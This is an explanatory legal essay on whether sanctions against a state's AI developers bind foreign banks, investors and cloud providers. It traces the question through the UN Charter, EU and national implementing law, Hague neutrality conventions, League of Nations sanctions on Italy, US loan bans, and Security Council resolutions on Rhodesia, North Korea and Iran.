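# Whether sanctions on a state's AI developers can bind private lenders, investors and cloud providers

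## What is a sanction, and whom does it legally bind?

A sanction is a restriction that a state or an international body places on dealings with a state, a company or a person, in order to change conduct or deny resources. Governments have long sanctioned arms makers, banks and shipping firms, and they now also sanction organisations that build AI models. Building a large model takes a lot of money and thousands of specialised chips. The developer often gets both from private parties in other countries: private financiers (banks, funds and companies that lend, invest or move money) and compute providers (cloud companies that rent out computing power from their data centres). When a government sanctions the developer, often no law requires these outsiders to stop dealing with it. Where one does, it is usually a law of their own country.

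The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law, called "sanction" an imprecise term in its commentary on state responsibility and noted that the relevant chapter of the UN Charter refers only to "measures". People use the word both for measures that the UN Security Council decides on and for embargoes that one state imposes alone. The Commission did not think a lone embargo needed special justification, whatever the motive, so long as it broke no obligation that the embargoing state owed to the target. Such an embargo creates no duty for other states, whereas a Security Council decision can bind every UN member.

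### The three-link chain

Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits members to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of force, up to a complete interruption of economic relations with a country. Under Article 48, in Chapter VII (the part of the Charter on threats to the peace), the members carry out these measures. The parties to the Charter are states, so a bank in Zurich or a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has made no commitment to the Council. Such companies are not parties to ordinary treaties either. The Council has at times addressed demands to armed groups and other private actors, but a bank or cloud company is normally bound only by domestic law.

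Sanctions usually come to bind private parties in three steps. An international obligation binds the state, a domestic statute or regulation turns that obligation into a rule for persons, and those persons then have a duty backed by a penalty. The Stockholm Process' *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective*, the final report of a Swedish-led project on UN sanctions, similarly describes "a chain of actions" running from the Security Council to the member states and their agencies, with some part for the private sector.

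The freeze on Yemeni assets involves UN, EU and national law. The Security Council set up the sanctions in 2014. The EU carried them out through *Regulation 2014/1352* (2014), which freezes everything that listed people own or control and forbids anyone to make funds available to them. The regulation binds a bank in Frankfurt without any act of a national parliament because EU regulations are "directly applicable in all Member States", in the words of a later sanctions regulation (Council of the European Union, 2017). National law sets the penalties. In Germany, a breach of financial sanctions may be an administrative offence or, in certain cases, a crime under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (Bundesbank, 2022).

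Outside the EU, states implement UN Security Council resolutions in different ways. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, found that some constitutions make treaty obligations, including Council resolutions, part of national law. Other states have passed a standing "UN act" for this purpose, and some write a new rule for each resolution.

National courts can also strike down the domestic law that implements a UN sanction. The Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it associated with terrorism, and the British Treasury did so by two orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government carry out Council resolutions with almost no scrutiny by Parliament. In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), the UK Supreme Court quashed one order entirely and the central article of the other, holding that the 1946 Act did not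 authorise them. The first order allowed a freeze on reasonable suspicion, a test that the resolutions did not contain. The second gave people on the UN's list no way to challenge their listing in court.

The United Kingdom still had a duty to the United Nations after the restrictions were quashed, and Lord Hope warned that the country would be in breach if domestic law gave no effect to the UN's listings. But when the UK Supreme Court settled its order a week later, it said the quashed restrictions had been "of no effect in law", although the banks had been complying with them all along. The Treasury's counsel asked for a delay of some weeks, arguing that banks would keep the money frozen in the meantime. The majority refused, because a delay could have that effect only if the banks misunderstood their own legal position. A state can therefore be in breach of its duty to the UN while its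 banks break no law by releasing money. Banks' compliance is also weak evidence that any law requires it.

Whether a sanction reaches private persons also depends partly on the wording of the international obligation. Article 2(5) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from assisting any state against which the United Nations is taking enforcement action. This duty concerns what governments themselves do, and it may not cover a private loan. A duty to prohibit goes further, because it requires the state to forbid conduct by private persons under its jurisdiction. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons, uses this form. Under *Recommendation 7*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, countries should require "all natural and legal persons within the country" to freeze listed assets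 without delay.

### Which state's law applies

If domestic law makes a sanction binding, it matters which state's law applies. States claim the power to regulate conduct on three main grounds: it happens on their territory, one of their nationals does it (a company counts as a national of the state where it is incorporated), or it happens abroad but has effects at home. In 2006, the United Nations secretariat, writing for the International Law Commission, described territory as the traditional basis and regulating nationals abroad as relatively exceptional. It added that states increasingly regulate conduct abroad that affects their interests, notably through criminal and commercial law. The effects ground is the most contested of the three, and the secretariat conceded that some might doubt whether state practice was uniform enough to codify.

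The same paper separates the power to make a rule from the power to judge breaches and the power to enforce. For example, a state may validly forbid its own company to serve a customer from data centres abroad, but it cannot send its police to switch off the servers there.

The regulation that the European Union (2014) adopted over the threat to Ukraine's territory combines territory and nationality in a typical way. It applies within the Union, to nationals of member states anywhere, to companies incorporated under a member state's law anywhere, and to any other company for business done at least partly in the Union. As written, it does not cover business done wholly in Dubai by a European bank's subsidiary incorporated there, although it still binds the parent bank.

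Primary sanctions bind persons within the sanctioning state's own jurisdiction. The United States claims jurisdiction over anyone who routes a payment through its banks, which covers many dollar transactions between foreigners. With secondary sanctions, a state threatens to penalize foreigners for dealings outside its ordinary jurisdiction, usually by cutting off their access to its market or banks. A foreign bank can ignore the threat without breaking its own country's law, but it may well comply, since few international banks could give up access to dollars to keep one customer.

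### Whose developer, and what it needs

"A state's AI developers" can mean at least three kinds of organisation. A laboratory inside a defence ministry is part of the state, so a ban on assistance to the state covers it. A private contractor that builds models for the army is a harder case. The international rules on state responsibility extend to bodies outside government that exercise governmental authority. During the drafting, the United Kingdom complained that this phrase had no agreed definition, and the reply in the United Nations record was that no wording could solve the problem. The third kind is a private company that merely has its seat in the country and sells a chatbot. A treaty clause about "the state" does not ordinarily cover such a company unless the drafters add words to include it.

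Governments can identify a state's AI developers by naming companies one by one. A listed developer is one named on a sanctions or export-control list, whoever owns it. Governments can also use a proxy, such as a company's headquarters or ownership. The United States did this in a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres, which CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) covered on 16 November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, restrictions apply to data centres whose remote customers have their headquarters in higher-risk countries such as China, Russia and Iran. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* adds that firms must check whether Chinese state-owned enterprises own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. A headquarters test covers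 even a start-up with no government ties, but it might miss a state firm's subsidiary in a third country, which an ownership test can catch.

Whatever its ownership, a developer raises money by selling shares (equity) or by borrowing, sometimes with its chips as security. It also needs payment services, because some bank has to move the money. For computing power, it can buy chips or rent them. If it buys them, the hardware crosses a border, where customs officers and licensing offices can stop it. If it rents them, it sends code and data over a network to a data centre, possibly in another country, and gets a trained model back. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chinese AI firms were legally renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not buy, and that a US agency was mapping the practice.

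*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud infrastructure, which found that a small number of countries host most of the advanced AI computing capacity. A rule on rented chips therefore needs to consider the territory of fairly few states, which should make it easier to draft.

### The main tools

An asset freeze prohibits anyone from dealing in the listed person's property and from making funds or economic resources available to that person. The second prohibition affects lenders most. EU law defines "funds" to include financial benefits of every kind, so a loan clearly counts. It is much less clear whether an hour of rented computing is an "economic resource". The wording of freezes also differs between countries. The UK Supreme Court recorded that the British orders in the *Ahmed* case also barred anyone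 with notice of the freeze from providing financial services to the listed person.

A sectoral ban forbids a kind of finance or service to a whole country or industry without naming each recipient, such as all long-term loans to S's technology companies or all cloud services to its defence industry. The government does not have to list each company, and a developer cannot escape the ban by setting up a new company in the same country. The bank or cloud company must instead work out whether a customer belongs to the sector.

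Investment restrictions are narrower. They bar a state's own investors from buying shares in certain foreign companies, or require investors to notify the government first. They target equity and similar stakes, so they may not cover an ordinary bank loan or a payment.

Export controls require a licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad, or to particular users. The best-known list of such users is the United States Commerce Department's Entity List. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting AI chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, officials review licence applications for listed firms with a presumption of denial. American controls also cover some chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to a sale between two foreign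 companies. An Entity List entry does not freeze a company's bank accounts or in itself forbid lending to it, but a bank that knowingly finances an illegal shipment may be liable.

### A developer in S, a bank in T, a data centre in U

Suppose a listed developer has its seat in state S, borrows from a bank in state T, and rents chips from a cloud company incorporated in T. The cloud company's data centre is in state U, and the company runs it directly rather than through a local subsidiary. The sanction, whoever imposes it, covers both loans and computing services.

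| Who imposes the sanction | The bank in T | The cloud company from T with servers in U |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Council | Must stop once T has a domestic rule | Must stop once T or U has a domestic rule |
| T alone | Must stop | Must stop, as a company of T, even if U allows the service |
| U alone | May go on lending, unless part of the business takes place in U | Must stop serving the developer from that data centre |
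| Some other state alone | May go on under T's law, but risks secondary sanctions, or a breach of primary ones if it pays through that state's banks | May go on under the law of T and U, but may lose its supply of chips through export controls |

The first row is the least likely to apply to the countries that lead in AI, because China and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council and either can veto such a decision under Article 27 of the Charter. In practice, sanctions on their developers will come from single states or from groups such as the EU, so most real cases fall in the lower rows.

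The effect of a treaty, resolution or regulation depends on who is bound, what conduct is covered, and who enforces it. The table shows only who is bound. A freeze in T could clearly end the loan but leave room for dispute over whether it covers the rented chips. Enforcement also differs at each link of the chain. At the international level, according to the Small Arms Survey, the Security Council's sanctions committees monitor whether member states comply, and a committee that finds a violation can recommend follow-up action to the Council. The authorities in T, not the committees, are responsible for prosecuting the bank. If T has passed the rule but never brings a case, the bank is still legally bound but has little reason to fear punishment.

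## What did older treaties require of states about private loans and supplies?

Before the First World War, international law would not have restricted the bank in T, even if S had been at war. The relevant rules were part of the law of neutrality, which governs dealings between states at war (belligerents) and states that stay out of the war (neutrals). A peace conference at The Hague wrote much of this law into treaties in 1907. One of them, Hague Convention V, covers war on land. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes its text as *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907).

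Under Article 7, a neutral state need not prevent the export or transport, to either side, of arms, munitions or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet", a phrase broad enough to cover AI chips.

Article 18 covers loans, but it deals with the lender and not the lender's government. Under Article 17, a neutral person loses the protection of neutrality by fighting or by acting in favour of one side. Under Article 18, loans and supplies do not count as acting in favour of one side, provided that the lender or supplier lives outside the territory the other side holds and the supplies do not come from there. So a banker in Amsterdam who lent to the German government would still have counted as a neutral in France. No article requires the neutral state to stop such loans, and it would be odd to infer such a duty when Article 7 tolerates even the private sale of guns.

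A warring state's navy could still stop a neutral merchant ship and seize contraband, meaning goods useful to the enemy's war effort.

### Telegraph companies and cloud companies

Article 8 of Convention V is the closest the old law comes to addressing rented computing power. A neutral state need not forbid or restrict a belligerent's use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. Under Article 9, any restriction the state imposes on these services, or on the exports in Article 7, must apply equally to both sides. The state must also ensure that private owners of cables and wireless equipment treat both sides equally. If France and Germany were at war and a neutral country's cable company carried only French messages, its government would have to intervene. Convention V rarely requires a state to police a private service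 in this way, and the company could comply by serving both sides or neither.

Article 3, however, bars a belligerent from building its own wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces, or from using a purely military station that it built there before the war and never opened to public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral state not to allow either. By analogy, an army that rents capacity from a public cloud company resembles a telegraph office's customer, while an army that installs its own servers in a neutral country looks more like the owner of a forbidden station.

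The analogy is weaker in other respects. Training a model in a data centre is closer to manufacturing than to carrying a message by cable, because it turns code and data into something new, which may have military uses. The articles also list particular equipment and contain no general term for communications, so a lawyer would have to argue that computing belongs with the telegraph. The convention applies only in war and, under Article 20, only if all the belligerents are parties to it. Governments mostly sanction AI developers in peacetime, when the convention neither restrains them nor requires anything of them.

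In a war where no other treaty applies, the analogy probably supports the view that a neutral state would not breach its duties merely because its cloud companies sold ordinary computing to a belligerent's developers. It gives much weaker support to a state that hosts a cluster built for one army.

### Warships and the *Alabama*

The naval treaty from the same conference, Hague Convention XIII, separates the state's own conduct from private trade more sharply. Article 6, as reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, bars a neutral state from supplying a belligerent with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind, directly or indirectly. Article 7 repeats the rule that the state need not prevent private exports of such goods.

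Article 8 makes an exception for ships. A neutral government must use "the means at its disposal" to prevent anyone from fitting out or arming a vessel within its jurisdiction if it has reason to believe the vessel will take part in hostilities against a country with which the government is at peace. It must also try to stop such a vessel from leaving if the vessel was adapted for war there, even partly.

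This exception grew out of American claims against Britain over the Confederate raider *Alabama*, which a private yard at the port of Liverpool built during the American Civil War. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two countries agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators, who would apply three rules. The third required a neutral to exercise due diligence "as to all persons within its jurisdiction", which plainly covered private shipbuilders. According to *The Treaty of Washington*, a history of the settlement, Britain denied in the treaty itself that the rules had been law during the war, but agreed to let the tribunal judge it by them.

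In their 1872 Geneva award, reproduced by the online legal collection Trans-Lex, the arbitrators held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure to meet its duties would create for a belligerent. American diplomats had warned Britain while the yard was still building the *Alabama*, but the British order to detain the ship came too late. Ships sent from Britain then delivered its equipment near Terceira, in the Azores. All five arbitrators found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*, and by four votes to one they awarded the United States $15,500,000 in gold. They refused to add the cost of chasing the raiders or the profits that shipowners might have made.

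The tribunal held that Britain could not excuse itself by pleading that its domestic law gave it too little power to act, or by relying on a Nassau court's acquittal of another raider, the *Florida*. Lord Hope's warning in the *Ahmed* case rests on the same principle. The award was against Britain, and the shipbuilder was not a party to it.

The tribunal treated coal differently from ships. Supplying coal was unneutral only when special circumstances of time, persons or place connected it with the use of a neutral port as a naval base. Computing power resembles coal in that almost any customer may want it, so by this reasoning a state would have to look at who was buying, when and for what. But no neutrality treaty applies that test to computing, and the ship rule in Convention XIII covers only vessels. That rule's phrase "the means at its disposal" also sounds weaker than the Geneva standard,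 since a government might again argue that its statutes gave it no means. Proposals for AI treaties now borrow the language of due diligence, usually without requiring compensation for breaches.

### American bankers, 1914 to 1917

In August 1914 the New York bank J.P. Morgan & Co. asked whether the American government would object to a loan to France. No statute prohibited the loan. William Jennings Bryan, the secretary of state, answered that loans to any country at war were "inconsistent with the true spirit of neutrality", and the bank abandoned the plan. In October President Woodrow Wilson privately accepted a distinction between loans offered to the public, which he still disliked, and bank credits that helped the Allies pay for American goods. By the autumn of 1915 American exports depended heavily on Allied borrowing. The government dropped its objection, and a syndicate led by Morgan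 sold a $500 million Anglo-French loan.

In November 1916 the US Federal Reserve Board warned banks to be careful about buying short-term foreign debt, but did not forbid it. By the time the United States entered the war in April 1917, Americans had lent the Allies well over two billion dollars and Germany a small fraction of that.

No law bound the bankers in this period, but the government's disapproval kept a large public loan off the market for more than a year, until it changed its mind and let the money through. The policy was impartial on paper but favoured the Allies in practice, because the Royal Navy controlled the Atlantic and only the Allies could collect their purchases. Equal permission for private lenders can therefore favour one side considerably.

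### Article 16 and the sanctions on Italy

Article 16 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, written in 1919 for the predecessor of the United Nations, set a very different rule. Members agreed that if one of them went to war in breach of its promises to seek a peaceful settlement, the others would immediately cut off trade and financial relations with it and prohibit dealings between their nationals and its nationals. They also agreed to prevent financial, commercial or personal dealings between the offender's nationals and those of any other state, "whether a Member of the League or not". *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law article on the League's powers, treats Article 16 as the first international agreement to use economic pressure to keep the peace.

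The ban on dealings between nationals required states to prohibit those dealings, and the clause about non-members required more than most governments could have done. Without a blockade, Belgium probably could not have stopped a New York bank from lending to Rome. States now use secondary sanctions to attempt something similar by threatening the foreign bank directly.

The Covenant also dealt with the conflict between taking sides and the impartiality that neutrality law required. Under Article 20, members accepted that the Covenant abrogated inconsistent obligations among themselves, so a member that had accepted Article 16 could hardly complain of unequal treatment when the others applied it. The Covenant did very little about private arms makers in peacetime. In Article 8, members agreed that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections" and asked the League's Council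 to advise on the problem.

Members soon tried to change whom Article 16 covered. The US State Department's notes to *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* record an amendment of 1921, replaced in 1924, that shifted the ban from nationals to residents but let governments extend it to nationals if they thought it expedient. If Italy were under sanctions, for example, the original wording required Britain to forbid its people to deal with an Italian merchant living in London, while the amendment would have let Britain allow it. The amendment never received the ratifications it needed, so the broader text still applied when the League used Article 16.

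On 7 October 1935 the members of the League's Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant by invading Ethiopia. A week later a committee of member states adopted a proposal for financial sanctions, which is reproduced in a schedule to an Act in the Irish Statute Book. Governments were to take "all measures necessary to render impossible" loans and bank credits to the Italian government, as well as subscriptions to loans it issued anywhere. Further items extended the ban to finance for companies and individuals on Italian territory.

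Ireland shows how the League's ban reached private banks through national law. On 21 October 1935, Joseph Walshe, the senior official in the Irish foreign ministry, told the country's envoy at the Vatican that the government intended to take the measures needed to put the proposal into effect (*Letter from Joseph P. Walshe to William J.B. Macaulay (Rome)*, 1935). The Irish minister had declined to vote for it unless the committee made clear that religious bodies in Rome, outside the Vatican, could still receive funds and raise loans abroad. That request would have been pointless if the ban had covered only the Italian state. The ban bound Irish banks because Parliament passed an Act, and the other participating governments used their own laws. Austria, Hungary and Albania, all League members, declined to take part, and the League could not issue orders to their banks.

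Some private creditors acted before their governments did. According to a 1935 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the chairman of the League's financial sub-committee pointed to American exporters' decision to stop giving Italy credit. His sub-committee felt it could not refuse to do the same. The United States was not a League member, so Article 16 did not require anything of those exporters.

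The effect of the financial ban is harder to judge. Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* credits the sanctions with a considerable effect on Italy's economy and notes that the Bank of Italy's gold reserves fell from 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to 3.9 billion by 20 October 1935. But the committee had adopted its financial proposal only six days earlier, so nearly all of the loss must have come before then, from preparations for war and perhaps from lenders who expected trouble. The sanctions did not stop the conquest of Ethiopia, and the League lifted them on 15 July 1936. They also left out oil, which Italy needed for its campaign, so the episode is a poor test of what a ban on private credit can do by itself.

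### Loans for the victim

The League also tried the opposite, steering private money towards a state under attack. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand traces the idea to the government of Finland. Under the League of Nations' *Convention on Financial Assistance* (1930), the victim would borrow on the private market and the other parties would guarantee the interest and repayments. Each government's share of the guarantee was proportional to its contribution to the League's budget, and the total was capped at 100 million gold francs a year. A few governments, mainly the great powers, would give larger "special guarantees" so that bondholders were paid on time even if other guarantors were slow to pay.

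Private banks had no duty to subscribe to these loans. Their governments promised to open their financial markets to the bonds and to avoid any measure that might weaken the assistance, and the guarantee was supposed to make the bonds attractive. The convention also contained a small asset freeze. If the League's Council ordered it, the trustees who handled the payments had to withhold money due to the government or inhabitants of a territory under Article 16 sanctions, including private bondholders. The trustees had to pay out the money, with any interest earned, once the Council thought sanctions were no longer justified.

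The scheme never started, and the treaty's entry in the UK Parliament's *Convention concerning War* still has no date of entry into force. The scheme needed ordinary guarantees worth at least 50 million gold francs a year, which required states that together carried about half of the League's budget. It also needed special guarantees from at least three governments. Hansard (1934), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists only Denmark, Finland and Persia as having ratified by that December. None of them held a permanent seat on the Council, the main qualification for giving a special guarantee. A cable from Geneva in Papers Past's *Victims of Agression* reported that the scheme was open only to states that carried out a planned disarmament convention, and the disarmament talks were failing.

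### The American loan bans

No treaty required the United States to regulate private lenders, but it did so by statute. The Johnson Act of April 1934 made it a crime for anyone within American jurisdiction to lend to a foreign government that was in default on its debts to the United States, or to buy or sell its new bonds. Offenders risked a fine of up to $10,000, five years in prison, or both. Congress wanted to punish countries that had stopped repaying their First World War debts, and the Act applied to aggressors and victims alike. By that summer Britain, France and Italy were all in default, while Finland, which kept paying, could still borrow. The Act did not cover ordinary commercial credit, so an American exporter could still let an Italian firm pay later.

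The Neutrality Acts grew out of a suspicion that bankers and arms makers had drawn the United States into the war in 1917, which a Senate inquiry under Gerald Nye had spent months investigating. The Act of August 1935 required an embargo on arms to all belligerents once the president proclaimed a state of war, but it did not cover loans. In February 1936 Congress banned lending to belligerent governments and dealing in their new securities, although the president could exempt normal short-term trade credit. Congress extended the rules to civil wars in 1937. In 1939 it allowed arms sales again, for cash, but kept the loan ban.

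Like the policy of 1914, these laws treated both sides alike, but a banker who broke them could now go to prison. Britain and France therefore paid for American weapons from their gold and dollar holdings after 1939. Britain had nearly exhausted its holdings by the end of 1940, and in March 1941 the Lend-Lease Act authorised the American government to supply the goods itself. The ban on private credit had held, but the government was now using public money to help one side, which would have violated the older law of neutrality.

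### How the default moved

Under the Hague conventions a neutral state was "not called upon" to prevent private exports, but this wording gave merchants no right against their own government. A state could always forbid its people to lend or sell, as long as it met any requirement of impartiality that applied. The Johnson and Neutrality Acts relied on this freedom, so they needed no change in international law.

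Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant was the main departure from the older rules because it obliged states to stop their nationals' loans and to take sides in doing so. But it depended on each member deciding that the duty had arisen and then passing a law, and the 1935 sanctions showed that some would not. In 1945 the UN Charter moved the decision to the Security Council. Where the Council has not acted and no other treaty applies, the older position largely survives, so state T may forbid its bank to lend to a developer in state S but has no general duty to do so.

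## How do Security Council resolutions and financing treaties reach private firms?

Before the Security Council can order sanctions or any other enforcement measure under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 2004 the Council applied the phrase to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without singling out a country, so it could probably apply it to a dangerous AI programme too.

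A decision that follows such a finding binds every member under Article 25, whether or not the resolution mentions that article. Only four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 explicitly invoked it, three of them about Iraq, according to a United Nations survey of practice.

Article 41 allows the Council to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" as well as trade. The Hague conventions let a neutral state leave its cable companies unrestricted, but the Council can order UN members to cut cable links. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Tadić* case (1995) that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The Council could therefore order states to end a developer's remote access to foreign data centres, although it has not yet taken any such measure against an AI developer.

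Article 48 lets the Council place a duty on all members or only on some, so it could address a resolution on rented chips to the few countries that host most of them. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over other treaties, so State T could not use an investment treaty with S to excuse its bank's loans.

### "Shall prevent" and "urges"

How far a resolution reaches private firms depends first on what it requires states to do. In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. *Security Council resolution 253* (1968), adopted in response, contains both duties that matter for private lenders. Under paragraph 4, member states "shall not make available" funds for investment to the regime or to any commercial or industrial undertaking in Rhodesia, and they must prevent their nationals and anyone in their territories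 from doing so. This second duty covered private loans, such as a bank's loan to a Rhodesian mine. Paragraph 7 required states to apply the ban despite any earlier contract, so a bank could not use a loan agreement signed before the vote as a defence.

The paragraph covered "any other financial or economic resources", with exceptions for pensions and for medical, educational, humanitarian and news purposes. States outside the UN, such as Switzerland at the time, were only asked to comply.

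Firms' obligations still depended on their own country's law. In 1971 the United States Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which in effect let American firms import Rhodesian chrome again. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) a federal appeals court accepted that the United States was breaking its obligation under the UN Charter but held that Congress had the power to breach it. The imports remained legal under American law until Congress repealed the amendment in 1977.

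*Security Council resolution 569* (1985), on apartheid South Africa, only "urges" states to act, so no state had to adopt the measures it suggested. These included suspending new investment and guaranteed export loans, and prohibiting sales of computer equipment that the army and police might use. The computer sales ban is the closest any of these resolutions comes to a sanction on computing power. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands that South Africa Immediately Lift State of Emergency* (1985) records that the Council did not adopt an amendment that would have referred to Chapter VII. Britain and the United States abstained on resolution 569.

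Five days after the vote, Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed, although the resolution did not require them to. South Africa suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt at the start of September. The banks had commercial reasons to leave, including the state of emergency and pressure from their own customers, so the episode provides little evidence about the effect of a non-binding resolution.

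"Calls upon" is harder to classify than "shall" or "urges". In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that whether a Council resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes. The Court found that a paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" created duties. A bank's lawyer therefore has to consider more than the verb, although "decides that all States shall" leaves much less room for dispute.

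### Laws against private financing

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001), which, unlike the sanctions on Rhodesia, has no target country and no end date. States must make it a crime for their nationals, or anyone in their territory, to wilfully provide or collect funds for terrorist acts. They must also prohibit the same people from making funds, economic resources or "financial or other related services" available to terrorists, including through companies that terrorists own or control. States had 90 days to report on what they had done (United Nations, 2001). The Council acted much like a legislature by telling every state what to put into its criminal law.

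*Resolution 1540* (2004) used the same technique for weapons of mass destruction. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring such weapons, and from financing or assisting anyone who tries. Paragraph 3(d) adds controls on funds and services connected with exports, such as financing and transport. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that governments conceived and received the text as enforceable law, and that it became a text the five permanent members could agree on. Adoption was not easy, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Council held an open debate on it six days before the vote.

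A footnote to the resolution limits its use as a model for AI. The footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A resolution on AI with the same footnote would cover a criminal group that trained a dangerous model, and perhaps a start-up that broke its own country's rules. It would not cover a company that S had licensed to build the model, which is usually the kind of company a sanctioning government wants to target.

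### North Korea and Iran

The Security Council's resolutions on North Korea and Iran concern state programmes, and over the years the Council extended them from weapons parts to ordinary finance. The table lists the clauses that matter most to private lenders and suppliers.

| Resolution | What it asks of states | What it means for a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006), North Korea | Freeze the assets of listed persons and ensure that nobody in their territory makes funds or economic resources available to them | No loans to anyone on the list |
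| 2094 (2013), North Korea | Prevent financial services that could contribute to the banned weapons programmes | No loans or payments for the programmes, even if the customer is not on a list |
| 2321 (2016), North Korea | Prohibit public and private financial support for trade with the country, unless the sanctions committee approves | No export credit or trade insurance, whatever the goods |
| 2375 (2017), North Korea | Prohibit joint ventures with North Korean entities, including existing ones | Investors must close the business |
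| 1737 (2006), Iran | Prevent financial assistance, investment and services related to banned nuclear and missile items | No finance for those items |
| 1747 (2007), Iran | "Calls upon" states not to make new grants or cheap loans to the government | No direct effect on a commercial lender |
| 1929 (2010), Iran | Require firms to exercise vigilance where they have reasonable grounds to believe that business could contribute to banned activities | A duty to check, and in practice to refuse doubtful business |

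The Council strengthened some of these clauses over time. In 2009 it called upon states to prevent financial services that might help North Korea's weapons programmes, and in 2013 it decided that they must. In the equivalent clause for Iran, it only ever called upon states to do so.

No clause in the table mentions computing. Resolution 2397 (2017) comes closest, because it bans the supply to North Korea of all goods in two chapters of the international customs code that include computers and chips. A company that shipped a server to Pyongyang would clearly be supplying banned goods. If the same company let a North Korean laboratory use a server in Malaysia, only data would cross the border, and a lawyer alleging a breach would have to rely on other clauses, such as the freeze on listed persons or the suspension of scientific and technical cooperation in resolution 2321. The Council dealt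 with a similar problem in 2008, when it confirmed that the freeze in its al-Qaida sanctions applies to resources used for "Internet hosting or related services". Drafters could use similar wording to extend a freeze to cloud companies.

### The return of the Iran sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the Council suspended its sanctions in resolution 2231. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* describes a clause under which the sanctions would return 30 days after a party notified the Council of "significant non-performance", unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions, which reversed the veto's usual effect. France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notice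 in August 2025. The Council adopted no resolution to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the old sanctions returned. In the Council's March 2026 debate, Russia's representative argued that the three European states had lost the right to use the clause through their own violations of the deal, and both countries pointed to the American withdrawal in 2018. They also argue that resolution 2231 ended on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. The second argument depends on the first, because under paragraph 9 the resolution would not end on schedule if the old sanctions had already returned. If the European notice was valid, they had returned three weeks earlier. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three states could still invoke the clause, and the Charter does not require any court to decide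 that. Iran's chargé d'affaires repeated in a letter of 2 December that all measures under the resolution had lapsed, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

Their refusal has disabled the UN bodies that monitor compliance. The sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), which also cites diplomats as saying that Russia and China rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April for the committee's panel. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which was due to expire nine days later, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Eleven members voted in favour. Britain's ambassador insisted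 that the sanctions remained binding on every member. China's ambassador said that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, in remarks reproduced in Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026).

One alternative is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the expert panel there in 2024 (Business Standard, *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). By October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

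Firms in different countries face different law under the same disputed resolutions. A bank in Frankfurt has to freeze the assets of the Iranians on the UN's list because the EU put the measures back into its own law. China denies that the measures are in force, so a bank in Shanghai has little reason to expect a Chinese regulator to enforce them. If the European reading is right, China breaches Article 25 every time it tolerates a forbidden loan, but the bank breaks no Chinese law by making one.

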